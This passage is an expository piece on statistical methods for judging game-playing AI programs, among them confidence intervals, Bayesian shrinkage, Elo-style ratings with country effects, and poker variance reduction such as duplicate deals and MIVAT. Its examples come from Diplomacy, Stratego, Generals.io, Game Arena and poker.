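This doesn't establish that Solly and these players were equally good. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.12 units per hand to a gain of 0.46, so Solly might be slightly worse than they are or a lot better. If its true advantage is 0.17 units per hand, detecting it with 80% power would take about 600 hands. An evaluator who wants to show that a program is "at the level of" experts should decide beforehand how much worse it could be and still qualify, then play until the interval excludes any larger deficit.

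Dewey and colleagues also cite Solly's win rate of 54%. With three players, the average win rate depends on how often bids succeed, because one player wins the hand when a bid succeeds and two win when it fails. The 54% therefore can't be judged against a fixed baseline of 50%. Money is the better measure because the players' gains and losses always add up to zero.

Solly's two-player results show how playing more hands reduces the uncertainty in a win rate. Solly played 100 hands against the human experts, in a version with five-digit hands, and won 10 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10. It played 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 language model, in the three-digit version, and won 9 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. The win rates are almost the same, but only the one against o3 is clearly more than luck.

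### The luckiest of many players

Two people in the Diplodocus tournament had higher average scores than either version of the program. One averaged 35% over two games, and the other scored 29% in their only game. That is too few games to tell whether either person was better than Diplodocus.

Eighteen of the 62 humans played only one or two games, and one of the 18 averaged 35% or higher. Suppose all 18 were exactly as good as the average human in this tournament, who scored about 13%, and each played two games. The spread for the humans in the table is about 22 points, so a two-game average has a standard error of 22/√2, or 16 points. Roughly one in twelve such averages would be 35% or higher, so we should expect one or two of the 18 to score that high by luck alone.

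The 35% would be weak evidence of this person's skill even if somebody had picked them out before the tournament. It is weaker still because they were picked out afterwards for that result. Picking out the highest score also affects the programs' results, though less. If the two versions of Diplodocus are equally good, the higher of their averages will be about two points too high on average.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared average scores only among participants with more than two games, and ranked only those with at least five. These results, like Cicero's top 10% ranking, can depend on the cutoff, and an evaluator who sets the cutoff after seeing the scores can pick one that puts a preferred player first.

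Bayesian methods avoid the cutoff. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a guess about how much expected scores differ between players before anyone has played. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 13% with a standard deviation *τ* of five points. The estimate for each player is then

13% + *w* × (measured average − 13%), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

The weight *w* is close to zero after a few games and approaches one after many.

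| Player | Games | Measured average | Bayesian estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 22% |
| Human B | 57 | 22% | 20% |
| Human A | 13 | 25% | 18% |
| The two-game player | 2 | 35% | 15% |

The two-game player drops from first to last, and Human B overtakes Human A. But the five points were an assumption, and with a prior twice as wide, Human A is again just ahead of Human B, though the two-game player is still last. An evaluator should report the rankings under several priors, or estimate the prior from the players' results.

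With a flat prior, the Bayesian interval is the same as the ordinary one, but it can be read as a statement about probability. With this prior and the borrowed standard error, there is a more than 99% chance that Cicero's expected score in the league was above 14.3%, and a 57% chance that it was above 25%.

### Lopsided scores

These calculations assume that averages follow a bell curve. Single Diplomacy scores don't, since many are zero and a few are very high. An evaluator can check whether this matters with the *bootstrap*, which uses the measured scores as a stand-in for all the games the player might have played. For SearchBot, a computer would draw 116 scores at random from its actual 116, allowing repeats, and average them. It would do this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range spanned by the middle 95% of the averages.

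The bootstrap interval for SearchBot, with wins, draws and losses scored as above, is about 21% to 33%. The ordinary formula gives 20% to 33%, so with 116 games the lopsided scores hardly affect the interval.

After seven games, a single new result can still change a player's average a lot. The lowest-ranked human in the Diplodocus tournament averaged 1% over seven games, with a standard error of one point. Taken literally, that puts the person's expected score almost certainly below 3%, but one 40% result in an eighth game would have raised the average to 6%. The standard error is tiny because the person hadn't yet had a good game, and the bootstrap can't fix this because it only resamples the existing scores.

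### Repeated opponents

The formula *σ*/√*n* also assumes that the games are independent. In the Diplodocus tournament, the same 62 people played each other repeatedly, and Humans B and C together filled 108 seats. If Human B is unusually hard for Diplodocus to play against, every game with Human B pulls the program's average down.

Statisticians call groups of related results *clusters*. In the simplest case, each cluster has *m* games and any two results within it have correlation *ρ*. The standard error is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

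√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Suppose a program plays 50 games over ten evenings, five each evening against a new group of people. If the correlation between games on the same evening is 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √1.4, or 1.18, so a standard error of 4 points becomes 4.7. The 50 games then give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

Real tournaments are harder to analyze because the same people play in different combinations at each table. An evaluator can instead leave out each person's games in turn and see how much the program's average changes. In the Cicero league, the first person to leave out is the regular who averaged 35.1%, because they played in 11 of the 40 games.

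How much repeated opponents matter also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The choice of people adds no error to an estimate of how well Diplodocus plays against these 62 people. But if the evaluator wants to know how it would do against Diplomacy experts in general, the 62 are a sample, and more games with the same people won't enlarge it. In that case, 50 new opponents would be more useful than 50 extra games with Human B.

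### Stopping when ahead

Developers who stop testing at the first significant lead and report the ordinary confidence interval will too often conclude that a program is strong. Suppose a program of exactly average strength plays up to 100 games, and its developers check the score after every ten. At each check, the score has a 5% chance of being significantly above or below the baseline. The chance that this happens at least once in the ten checks is about 19%.

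The simplest protection is to fix the number of games beforehand. Developers who want the option to stop early can set a stricter threshold at each check. With ten checks, the threshold is about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Players can stop early too. In their 2021 test of DORA on two-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues asked top players for ten games each. They allowed unlimited practice against the program beforehand but asked players not to cancel any game once the real matches had begun. The five people who took part finished 26 games rather than 50, so some must have stopped early. Anyone who quit after a run of losses would have a record that understated their skill. In the Diplodocus tournament, the programs played 50 games each, but the humans chose how many to play. A person who left after two good games kept an average that more games would probably have lowered.

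### Twenty games against a champion

Two-player matches can give a clear answer with far fewer games. The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer over 20 games, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Paying for results is safer in a two-player game than in Diplomacy because there is no third player to collude with.

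A *sign test* checks whether a result like this could be luck. It ignores the draws and treats each of the other 16 games as a fair coin toss. Sixteen tosses can come out in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. Ataraxos wins all 16 games in one of these and exactly 15 in another 16, so the chance of it winning at least 15 is 17/65,536, or about 0.00026.

Ataraxos scored 85%, counting a draw as half a win. The match was decisive because this score was 35 points above the break-even score of 50%, while Diplodocus was only about 13 points above its baseline. Their results were equally noisy, with a spread of 28 points per game for both. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so a close match would have taken far longer. Showing that a player who wins 55% of games is better than the opponent takes about 780 games when there are no draws.

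Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was adapting to the program. He knew it wouldn't adapt to him. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos, according to AtaraxosAI's online archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

The sign test is still useful if earlier games affected later ones. If Ataraxos never had more than an even chance of winning a decisive game, whatever had happened before it, the probability of a score of 15–1 or better would be at most 0.00026. So Ataraxos was almost certainly the favourite in at least some games. But the test can't show whether Niemeijer would have found a winning plan by the fortieth game.

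The same researchers ran longer matches in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side instead of 40. They started these matches before they had finished training the part of the program that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, so the first three opponents faced a version that didn't search ahead.

| Opponent | Version | Wins–losses–draws | Score | Chance of a result this good between equals |
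| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sébastien Crot | Without search | 36–12–2 | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Axel Hangg | Without search | 29–17–4 | 62% | 0.05 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Without search | 26–21–3 | 55% | 0.28 |
| Pim Niemeijer | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% | 0.008 |

Ataraxos won all four matches. The first one against Niemeijer is weak evidence by itself, even with 50 games, but the four together are very strong evidence. Ataraxos won 122 of the 186 decisive games, and the chance of winning at least that many against equally strong opponents is about one in 80,000.

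Sokota and colleagues write that the version with search "substantially outperformed" the one without it. The two matches against Niemeijer don't establish this, because the improvement is 12 points with a standard error of about nine. The researchers also chose Niemeijer for the second match because he had lost the first by the smallest margin of the three players. A player chosen for doing best was probably a little lucky, so he could be expected to do slightly worse next time against any version. On the other hand, he had already played 50 games in which he could study a very similar program. The researchers' separate tests between programs are better evidence that search helps.

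### What one opponent can show

Twenty games against Niemeijer measure how well Ataraxos plays against one expert. Its results against other champions could differ, because they depend on the players' styles as well as their strength. Beating the strongest player therefore wouldn't be enough to show that Ataraxos was better than everyone. Without search, its Barrage scores ranged from 55% to 74% against three players who had each won two world titles, though some of this range is luck.

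The 2021 test of DORA had the opposite weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it against five players ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th on webDiplomacy in that two-player version. None of them had a winning record against DORA, but each played only about five games. Even a 5–0 result happens once in 32 times between equal players, so no single opponent's result was statistically significant. The pooled result shows that DORA was better than this group on average, but it might still have been weaker than one of them.

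Ataraxos also played 40 demonstration games against visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship and won 38. These games covered many more playing styles, which makes it less likely that the program had merely found a way to beat Niemeijer. But the visitors chose whether to play, and conditions at a busy event differ from those of a three-week match with prize money.

A program's results depend heavily on its opponents. Google DeepMind's earlier program DeepNash won 42 of 50 Stratego games (84%) on the website Gravon in 2022. That is almost the same as Ataraxos's 85% against Niemeijer, and it comes from more games. But Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival Ataraxos, point out that most serious players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents there were far below the top level and didn't know they were facing a bot. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration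 games and lost nine. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. More games on Gravon would have given a more precise estimate of DeepNash's strength against Gravon's players, but not against top players.

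## Ratings that adjust for opponents and starting position

A score like DeepNash's 84% on Gravon is hard to interpret unless we know how strong the opponents were. Rating systems account for this by estimating all players' strengths together from who played whom and the result of each game. In Diplomacy, they can also correct for the country each player drew.

### From two players to seven

The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a number. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score is

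1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. After each game, the federation adds *K* × (actual score − expected score) to a player's rating. If *K* is 20, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a loss.

An evaluator who already has all the results can instead find the ratings that best fit them as a whole. For two-player games, statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It ignores the order of the games, which suits a program that doesn't change during the test but works less well for people, who may improve.

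The two-player formula splits the score in proportion to 10^(rating/400), and the same rule works for seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues rated the Diplodocus tournament with a model in which each player's expected share of the score is proportional to

exp((*r* + *b*)/*c*).

Here *r* is the player's rating, *b* is the advantage or disadvantage of the starting country, and *c* = 400 log₁₀(e), or about 174. This value of *c* keeps the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead over another player means ten times their expected score. A player's expected score is their value divided by the sum of all seven players' values.

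A computer fits all the ratings and all seven country effects together, because a high score as France could come from a strong player, a strong country or weak opponents, and telling these apart requires results from the other games.

Results alone can't rate every player, because someone who scored zero in their only game would get a rating of minus infinity. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a prior, under which ratings follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 350 points. This assumption is weak because it allows for very large differences in skill. A player rated 350 points above six average opponents would expect 56% of the score.

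If the fit treats a 30% score as three-tenths of a win, one game between equally rated players provides information *p*(1 − *p*)/*c*² about a player's rating, with *p* = 1/7. The prior provides 1/350², about twice as much, so it counts for about two games. It pulls the rating of a player with two games roughly halfway to the middle, and barely affects the rating of a player with 50.

The lowest-ranked human in the tournament had an average score of 1% over seven games. Against average opponents, that score corresponds to a rating of about −490, but the published rating, which includes the effect of a prior, is −187. The same prior changes the rating of Diplodocus-High, which played 50 games, by only about four points.

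### What the starting country is worth

Here are the country effects that Bakhtin and colleagues fitted to the 200 games. The last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming all seven players have the same rating.

| Country | Effect *b* | exp(*b*/*c*) | Expected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | +59 | 1.40 | 19.7% |
| Turkey | +27 | 1.17 | 16.4% |
| Germany | +18 | 1.11 | 15.6% |
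| Russia | −16 | 0.91 | 12.8% |
| Italy | −21 | 0.89 | 12.4% |
| Austria | −24 | 0.87 | 12.2% |
| England | −43 | 0.78 | 10.9% |

Among equal players, France can expect almost twice England's score. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this roughly matches what Diplomacy players believe about no-press games. The order of the middle countries is much less certain. Scores have a standard deviation of about 22 points per game, so a country's average over 200 games has a standard error of about 1.6 points. France is more than three standard errors above the 14.3% average and England is about two below it, but the other five countries could all be average.

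The country effects are larger for a strong player. In this model, a player with Diplodocus-High's rating would be expected to score 26% as England and 41% as France against opponents rated zero. This difference between countries adds a spread of only about five points per game, while Diplodocus's scores had a spread of 28 points, so correcting for the country removes only about 3% of the variance (the square of the spread). The correction is still worth making, especially for people with few games.

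### The Diplodocus ratings

Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games. Humans A, B and C are the same people as in the earlier table.

| Rank | Player | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% | 50 |
| 2 | Human A | 162 | 25% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% | 50 |
| 4 | Human D | 138 | 22% | 7 |
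| 5 | Human B | 136 | 22% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% | 50 |
| 7 | Human E | 102 | 18% | 8 |
| 8 | Human C | 96 | 17% | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% | 50 |
| 43 | Lowest-ranked human | −187 | 1% | 7 |

Human A is rated above Diplodocus-Low despite a lower average score, and Humans D and B are rated above BRBot. One reason is that only the humans had to play against a program, as in the Cicero league. The four programs had an average rating of 108. A player rated 150 would expect to score 28% against six opponents rated zero, but only 26% if one of the six were rated 108. That difference alone is big enough to explain these changes in order. The strength of the human opponents and the countries each player drew also affect the order, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't publish how much each contributed.

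The ratings have no published error margins either, but we can convert the ones for the average scores. Near 27%, one percentage point corresponds to about nine rating points, so a standard error of four percentage points becomes about 35 rating points. For Human A, the standard error is about 55 rating points. The ratings correct a bias against the human players, but Diplodocus-High leads Human A by only 19 points, so the top places remain as uncertain as before.

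### What a single number hides

Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Game theorists call this pattern *non-transitive*. If each pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, when one player actually wins 70%.

Ratings in such a group also depend on who else enters. Suppose somebody enters a second copy of B, and every pair again plays equally often. Nobody's play has changed, but A now has two opponents it usually beats and averages 57%, while each B averages 50% and C falls to 43%.

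Something similar happens with language models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play chess, poker and other games against each other. In its two-player poker test, ten models played 20,000 hands per pairing. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, but it won 65% of its matches against eighth-placed Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against sixth-placed Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4 came third in total winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, so it would probably have looked weaker in a pool without that model.

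A rating can also mix skill at the game with the ability to follow its rules. In the chess test, a model that attempts four illegal moves in a row loses the game. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* proposes estimating these abilities separately. One part of its statistical model covers games that end early through timeouts or invalid moves, and another covers wins, draws and losses in the remaining games. It also describes each player by several skills instead of one.

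In seven-player Diplomacy, a single rating per program can fail to fit the results even with only two programs. In the 2021 tests, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The formula always gives the higher-rated program more than 1/7 (14.3%) of the score when it plays against six copies of the other, so no pair of ratings can fit both results.

### Programs among programs

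Researchers usually test Diplomacy programs against each other in one of two ways. In a population test, they fill the seats at random from a fixed pool of programs. In a one-against-six test, a single program faces six copies of another. Both tests take few resources and give very precise results.

Here is how the programs in Bakhtin and colleagues' population test did against people. SearchBot didn't play in the 2022 human tournament, so its score against people comes from its 116 webDiplomacy games in 2020, rescored by sum-of-squares.

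| Program | Score among programs | Score among humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |
| SearchBot | 7% | 31% |

For the four programs in the tournament, the two columns mostly agree. SearchBot is the striking exception. It scored half the baseline among programs and twice the baseline among people. The pool included several newer and stronger programs, which explains part of this. But DORA, in the same pool, scored almost twice as much as SearchBot, and then did slightly worse than an average player against humans. Someone who used the population test to choose between these two for games with people would have picked DORA, and probably been wrong. (The comparison isn't strict, because the human opponents were different and Bakhtin and colleagues had retrained DORA.)

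DORA learned without any human games, so nothing in its training pushed it toward human habits of cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how often each program's preferred orders matched the ones a human had chosen. DORA and a similar program that started from human play matched human choices less often as training went on, while Diplodocus-High stayed close to them and still became much stronger.

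Another test also estimated strength against people without recruiting any, by playing each program against six copies of HedgeBot, a program that searches for good orders starting from a network that imitates humans. DORA did far worse than Diplodocus-High in this test too. Six human-like programs are thus a better stand-in for human opponents than six arbitrary ones, though people may still exploit weaknesses that HedgeBot doesn't.

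*DipLLM* is a more recent case. Its developers tested five programs in no-press games, always with one program against six copies of another:

| Program | Average score | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 0.1 points |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 0.3 |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 0.1 |
| DORA | 5.7% | 0.1 |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 0.1 |

DNVI is the program similar to DORA that started from human play, and DipNet is an early program that imitates humans. DipLLM's lead over Cicero is about seven standard errors, so luck doesn't explain it. But *DipLLM* reports these scores for programs that choose their orders directly, without the search that Cicero normally does before each turn. In a separate test against six copies of Cicero that did search, DipLLM still won more than 1/7 of the games.

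DORA's 5.7% is less than half its score in the 2022 population, so a population score means little without the list of opponents. *DipLLM* chose that list partly by results, leaving out two weak language-model players to keep the field competitive. The scores in such a test don't have to average 14.3%, because the table counts only the lone player. These five average 11.6%, so the lone player did worse on average than the copies around it.

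The test is good evidence that DipLLM plays better than Cicero against these programs when neither uses search, but it is much weaker evidence of how DipLLM would do against human experts.

### A program on a public ladder

Ratings can be much more informative when a program plays enough games against people. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested a program on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online strategy game. In the two-player version, each player expands an army across a partly hidden map and tries to capture the other's base. The program won 946 (82.5%) of the 1,147 rated games it played between 8 April and 8 June 2026. Cicero played 40 games in about the same length of time.

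The 82.5% win rate combines results against opponents of very different strength. The program won 88% of its games against people with ladder ratings below 80, and 70% against people rated 100 or more. It beat the two top-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18, counting a few games played after the two months. These results correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. Against an equally strong player, the program would almost never do as well as 189–67, and would do at least as well as 32–18 about 3% of the time.

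Straka and colleagues also checked whether anyone else on the ladder might be better than the program. They recalculated everyone's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, merging accounts they knew belonged to the same person. The program came first, but with 14,616 players, a better player might have ranked below it through bad luck.

To estimate this risk, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole days of games, keeping results from the same day together, and recalculated all the ratings in each of 20,000 resamples. Because one of many players may get the highest rating by luck, they compared the program with whoever had the highest rating in each resample, not just with the original runner-up.

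| *K* | Games a rating mainly reflects | Program's lead | Chance that another player is rated as high | Same, among players with 100+ games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

Changing *K* hardly affects the size of the lead, but it does affect how certain the lead is. With *K* at 40, a rating depends mostly on a player's last ten games, so a short lucky run can lift somebody to the top. The low value makes better use of the program's long record, and the international chess federation uses it for its strongest established players.

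Straka and colleagues also used OpenSkill, a rating system that tracks how uncertain each player's rating is. The estimated chance that one of the players with at least 100 games was as good as the program was 0.7% to 2.3%, depending on the settings. When they let the uncertainty grow while a player was inactive, the chance rose to between 28% and 35%. They write that the program is the strongest player on the ladder with over 95% confidence under five of six rating methods. That count uses the 100-game minimum, which they chose after the fact, and leaves out the inactivity adjustment.

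The direct matches are therefore stronger evidence than the full ladder ranking. They show that the program was better than the two top-rated humans, while the ratings could underrate a strong player who had played few games. Either kind of evidence would be valuable for evaluating a Diplomacy program.

### Equilibrium ratings

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that redundant data can distort Elo ratings, as the second copy of B did above. It instead treats evaluation as a game, to try to make ratings depend less on which players enter.

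Suppose two players each secretly pick a program to play for them, and each wants to win. An equilibrium of this game is a mixture of programs, and a program's rating is its average score against that mixture. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium is to pick each a third of the time, so all three score 50%. If someone adds a second B, the two copies share B's third and every program still scores 50%.

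Researchers call this property *clone invariance*. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), a method called Nash averaging has this property in two-player zero-sum games, but later methods that use equilibria to rate players in larger games don't guarantee it.

Game Arena uses Liu and colleagues' approach to rate models in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, and the other six, including a seer and a doctor with special powers, try to identify them through discussion and votes. The roles have different chances of winning, so a model's ordinary win rate depends partly on which roles it drew. From 31,472 games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated how much each model contributes in each role, including a negative contribution for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the seer. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) introduced the public leaderboard,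 which ranks models by this "equilibrium rating" in Werewolf and by Elo in chess.

The simpler Diplodocus model gives each country one effect that applies to every player, so it can't show that a program is excellent as Turkey and poor as Italy. Separate ratings by country would show this, but a program with 50 games plays each country only about seven times, so those ratings would be extremely noisy.

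Equilibrium ratings would also need far more data. With ten programs, there are 11,440 ways to fill seven seats, even before assigning countries. Programs could play a useful sample of these games, but human experts couldn't.

An equilibrium determines how much each opponent counts, and it may give no weight to a program that resembles human players. An evaluator who wants to know how well a program does against human experts already knows which opponents matter, so a plain average of the program's results against those experts is a more direct measure.

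### Choosing which games to play

Evaluators can also run fewer games by choosing pairings as results come in. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that does this for 39 language models in ten games on Game Arena.

Every pairing starts with the same target number of games. The scheduler regularly fits Bradley–Terry ratings and divides the gap between two models by its standard error to get a confidence *q* that the leader really is better. Below 95% confidence, the target stays the same. Above that, the scheduler keeps only a fraction

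1 − *x*³, where *x* = (*q* − 0.95)/0.05.

A target of 100 games drops to 78 at 98% confidence and to 48 at 99%. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again.

The models played 147,015 games instead of 384,200, about 62% fewer, and the cost fell from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Plomecka and colleagues also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 of them and ordered 1.1% of pairs differently from the full tournament. When the same number of games was spread evenly, 2.1% of pairs were ordered differently.

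Stopping once a lead looks convincing normally produces too many false leads. But in simulations where Plomecka and colleagues knew the true strengths, the scheduler correctly ordered 99.87% of the pairs it ranked with more than 95% confidence. Many of those pairs probably differed widely in strength, and the error rate could be higher for closely matched ones.

A scheduler like this depends on sensible ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared several ranking methods by how quickly their errors shrink as data come in. Elo has known theoretical failures but was consistently reliable in practice. However, a newer method did significantly better on real data from Atari-playing programs.

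Adaptive scheduling would help much less with the hardest comparisons in Diplomacy. Nearly all of the savings came from lopsided pairings. Models within 40 rating points of each other used 96% of their maximum number of games, and Diplodocus-High and Human A are only 19 points apart. Human experts also can't play on demand.

### Why the scale needs human players

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change them. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model in their chess test to zero, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1,325. That number can't be compared with a human's chess rating, because it would have been higher if the test had included an even weaker model.

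For a rough outside comparison, they had the models play the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels and converted the results to ratings using a published list for chess engines. They warn that these ratings are less reliable for models stronger or weaker than all of those levels. The method also compares the models only with other programs, so comparing them with people would require linking engine ratings to human ratings.

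If humans play only humans and programs play only programs, any rating gap between the two groups fits the results equally well, so only games between the groups can determine it. Every game in the Diplodocus tournament included both humans and programs. The prior makes the ratings average about zero across all participants, so DORA's rating of −20 means it was slightly weaker than the average participant.

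A few games against people may not be enough to place a pool of programs on the human rating scale. Suppose one program plays 50 games against people, and its developers use the result to place the whole pool. That program's standard error of about 35 points then carries over to every other program, and more games among the programs won't reduce it. Having several different programs play people would be safer, partly because it would show whether their results all give the same gap between the program and human rating scales.

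The link also assumes that strength against programs carries over to people, but DORA outscored SearchBot among programs and then did worse against humans. DipLLM beat Cicero, and Cicero beat the average player in its league, so a rating list would put DipLLM above that average player too. DipLLM's developers would have to test it against people to find out whether it is stronger.

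## Subtracting the luck of the cards in poker

A rating adjusts for opponents and starting positions, but the results used to calculate it still include the luck of each game. Poker researchers have found ways to remove much of this luck from the result of each hand.

Poker researchers needed a way to subtract the luck of the cards. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and won by more than 90 mbb per hand. (An *mbb*, or milli-big-blind, is a thousandth of the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Professionals consider this margin huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) points out that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

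The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "no-limit" means they can bet all their chips at any time. Each player gets two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

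A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb per hand, according to *DeepStack* (2017), which describes matches between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals. Single-hand results in those matches had a standard deviation of about 24,000 mbb. With that much noise, an evaluator would need about 1.8 million hands to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50 mbb advantage.

### Playing the same cards twice

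One solution is to play each deal twice with the seats exchanged. Suppose a program gets a pair of aces against Anna's kings and wins 40 big blinds. At another table, Ben gets the aces against the program's kings and wins 30. The program is 10 big blinds ahead over the two hands, and better cards can't explain the lead because both sides held the same ones.

Carnegie Mellon used these *duplicate deals* in January 2017 to test Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program, which beat four leading professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands. In *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, Spice (2017) explains that the organisers paired the professionals. Each member of a pair was dealt the cards that Libratus held against the other. One member played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room. Without this separation, a player could have learned Libratus's cards from the partner holding them.

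The benefit of duplication depends on the correlation *ρ* between the program's results in the two hands. The standard error is √(1 + *ρ*) times what it would be with the same number of separate deals. A correlation of −0.5 therefore halves the number of hands needed, and a correlation of zero gives no benefit.

The program's good cards at one table go to its opponent at the other, so its results at the two tables are negatively correlated. But this cancels only part of the luck. If Anna folds her kings early and the program later loses all its chips with the same kings, most of the effect of the deal remains. Duplicate deals also don't remove the luck in the players' own random choices, such as whether to bluff.

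Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Its margin was 147 mbb per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with 99.98% statistical significance, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*. That margin and significance level imply a standard error of about 40 mbb, even after 120,000 hands. The match was easily long enough to establish Libratus's lead, but a lead of 50 mbb would have been inconclusive.

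Duplicate deals are hard to run with people, because a person who plays both halves of a pair will remember the cards. Programs that keep no memory between hands don't have this problem. Softmax's poker ladder for AI programs plays every shuffled deck twice, rotating the players by half the table's seats for the second hand.

### Correcting a result with a known average

The alternative is to play each hand once and correct the result by arithmetic. Suppose *X* is a program's result in a hand and *W* is some measure of how good its cards were. If the evaluator knows the average of *W* over all possible deals, *ω*, the corrected result is

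*X* − *c*(*W* − *ω*),

where *c* is a fixed number. Statisticians call *W* a *control variate*. The program gets a deduction when its cards were better than average and a bonus when they were worse. Over many hands, *W* − *ω* averages zero, so the correction leaves the average result unchanged. In other words, the corrected result is *unbiased*, or right on average.

The correction reduces the noise if *W* tends to be high when *X* is high. With the best choice of *c*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls to 1 − *r*² of its original value, where *r* is the correlation between *X* and *W*. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. To cut the standard deviation to a third, which reduces the number of hands needed by eight ninths, the correlation must be about 0.94.

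No simple measure of the starting cards is that good a predictor, because the shared cards that come later matter too. The *advantage sum*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2006, therefore makes a separate correction for every chance event. It uses a value function, *u*, for the program's result:

corrected result = result + Σ (average of *u* over all possible outcomes − *u* after the actual outcome).

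For each chance event in the hand, the evaluator subtracts the value after the event from the player's result and adds back the average value over the event's possible outcomes. MIVAT, which Martha White and Michael Bowling published in 2009, is a version of this method that works with any value function.

### One hand, step by step

Burch and colleagues illustrate these methods with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round follows with bets of four chips. A player whose card matches the shared card has a pair and wins. Otherwise the higher card wins.

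In their example hand, the program has a queen and its human opponent has a king. Both check, meaning they decline to bet. The shared card is a jack. The program checks, the human bets four chips and the program calls. The king wins, and the program loses five chips.

To correct this result, we need a policy and a value function, so we will invent both. The program never bets first or raises. It always calls a bet if it has a pair or a king, and otherwise calls half the time. The value function assumes that the human always checks in the first round and always bets in the second.

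With a queen against a king, the value function then gives these estimates after the shared card:

| Shared card | Chance | Program's expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | 1/2 | −3 chips |
| Queen | 1/4 | +5 |
| King | 1/4 | −3 |

The −3 is the average of losing five chips by calling and one by folding. Before the shared card, the average over all three rows is −1. The jack therefore cost the program two chips, and MIVAT adds them back. The private cards were unlucky as well. A queen against a king is worth −1, and the average over all possible deals works out at +0.4, so MIVAT adds another 1.4. The corrected result is

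−5 + 2 + 1.4 = −1.6 chips.

This is still two chips below the expected 0.4, because the program randomly chose to call. If it had folded, its raw result would have been −1 and its MIVAT result +2.4. This difference doesn't reflect a better or worse policy, since the same policy can produce either result.

### Using what the program might have held

AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, also corrects for the random choices of any player whose policy the evaluator knows. It combines these corrections with an older idea called *imaginary observations*.

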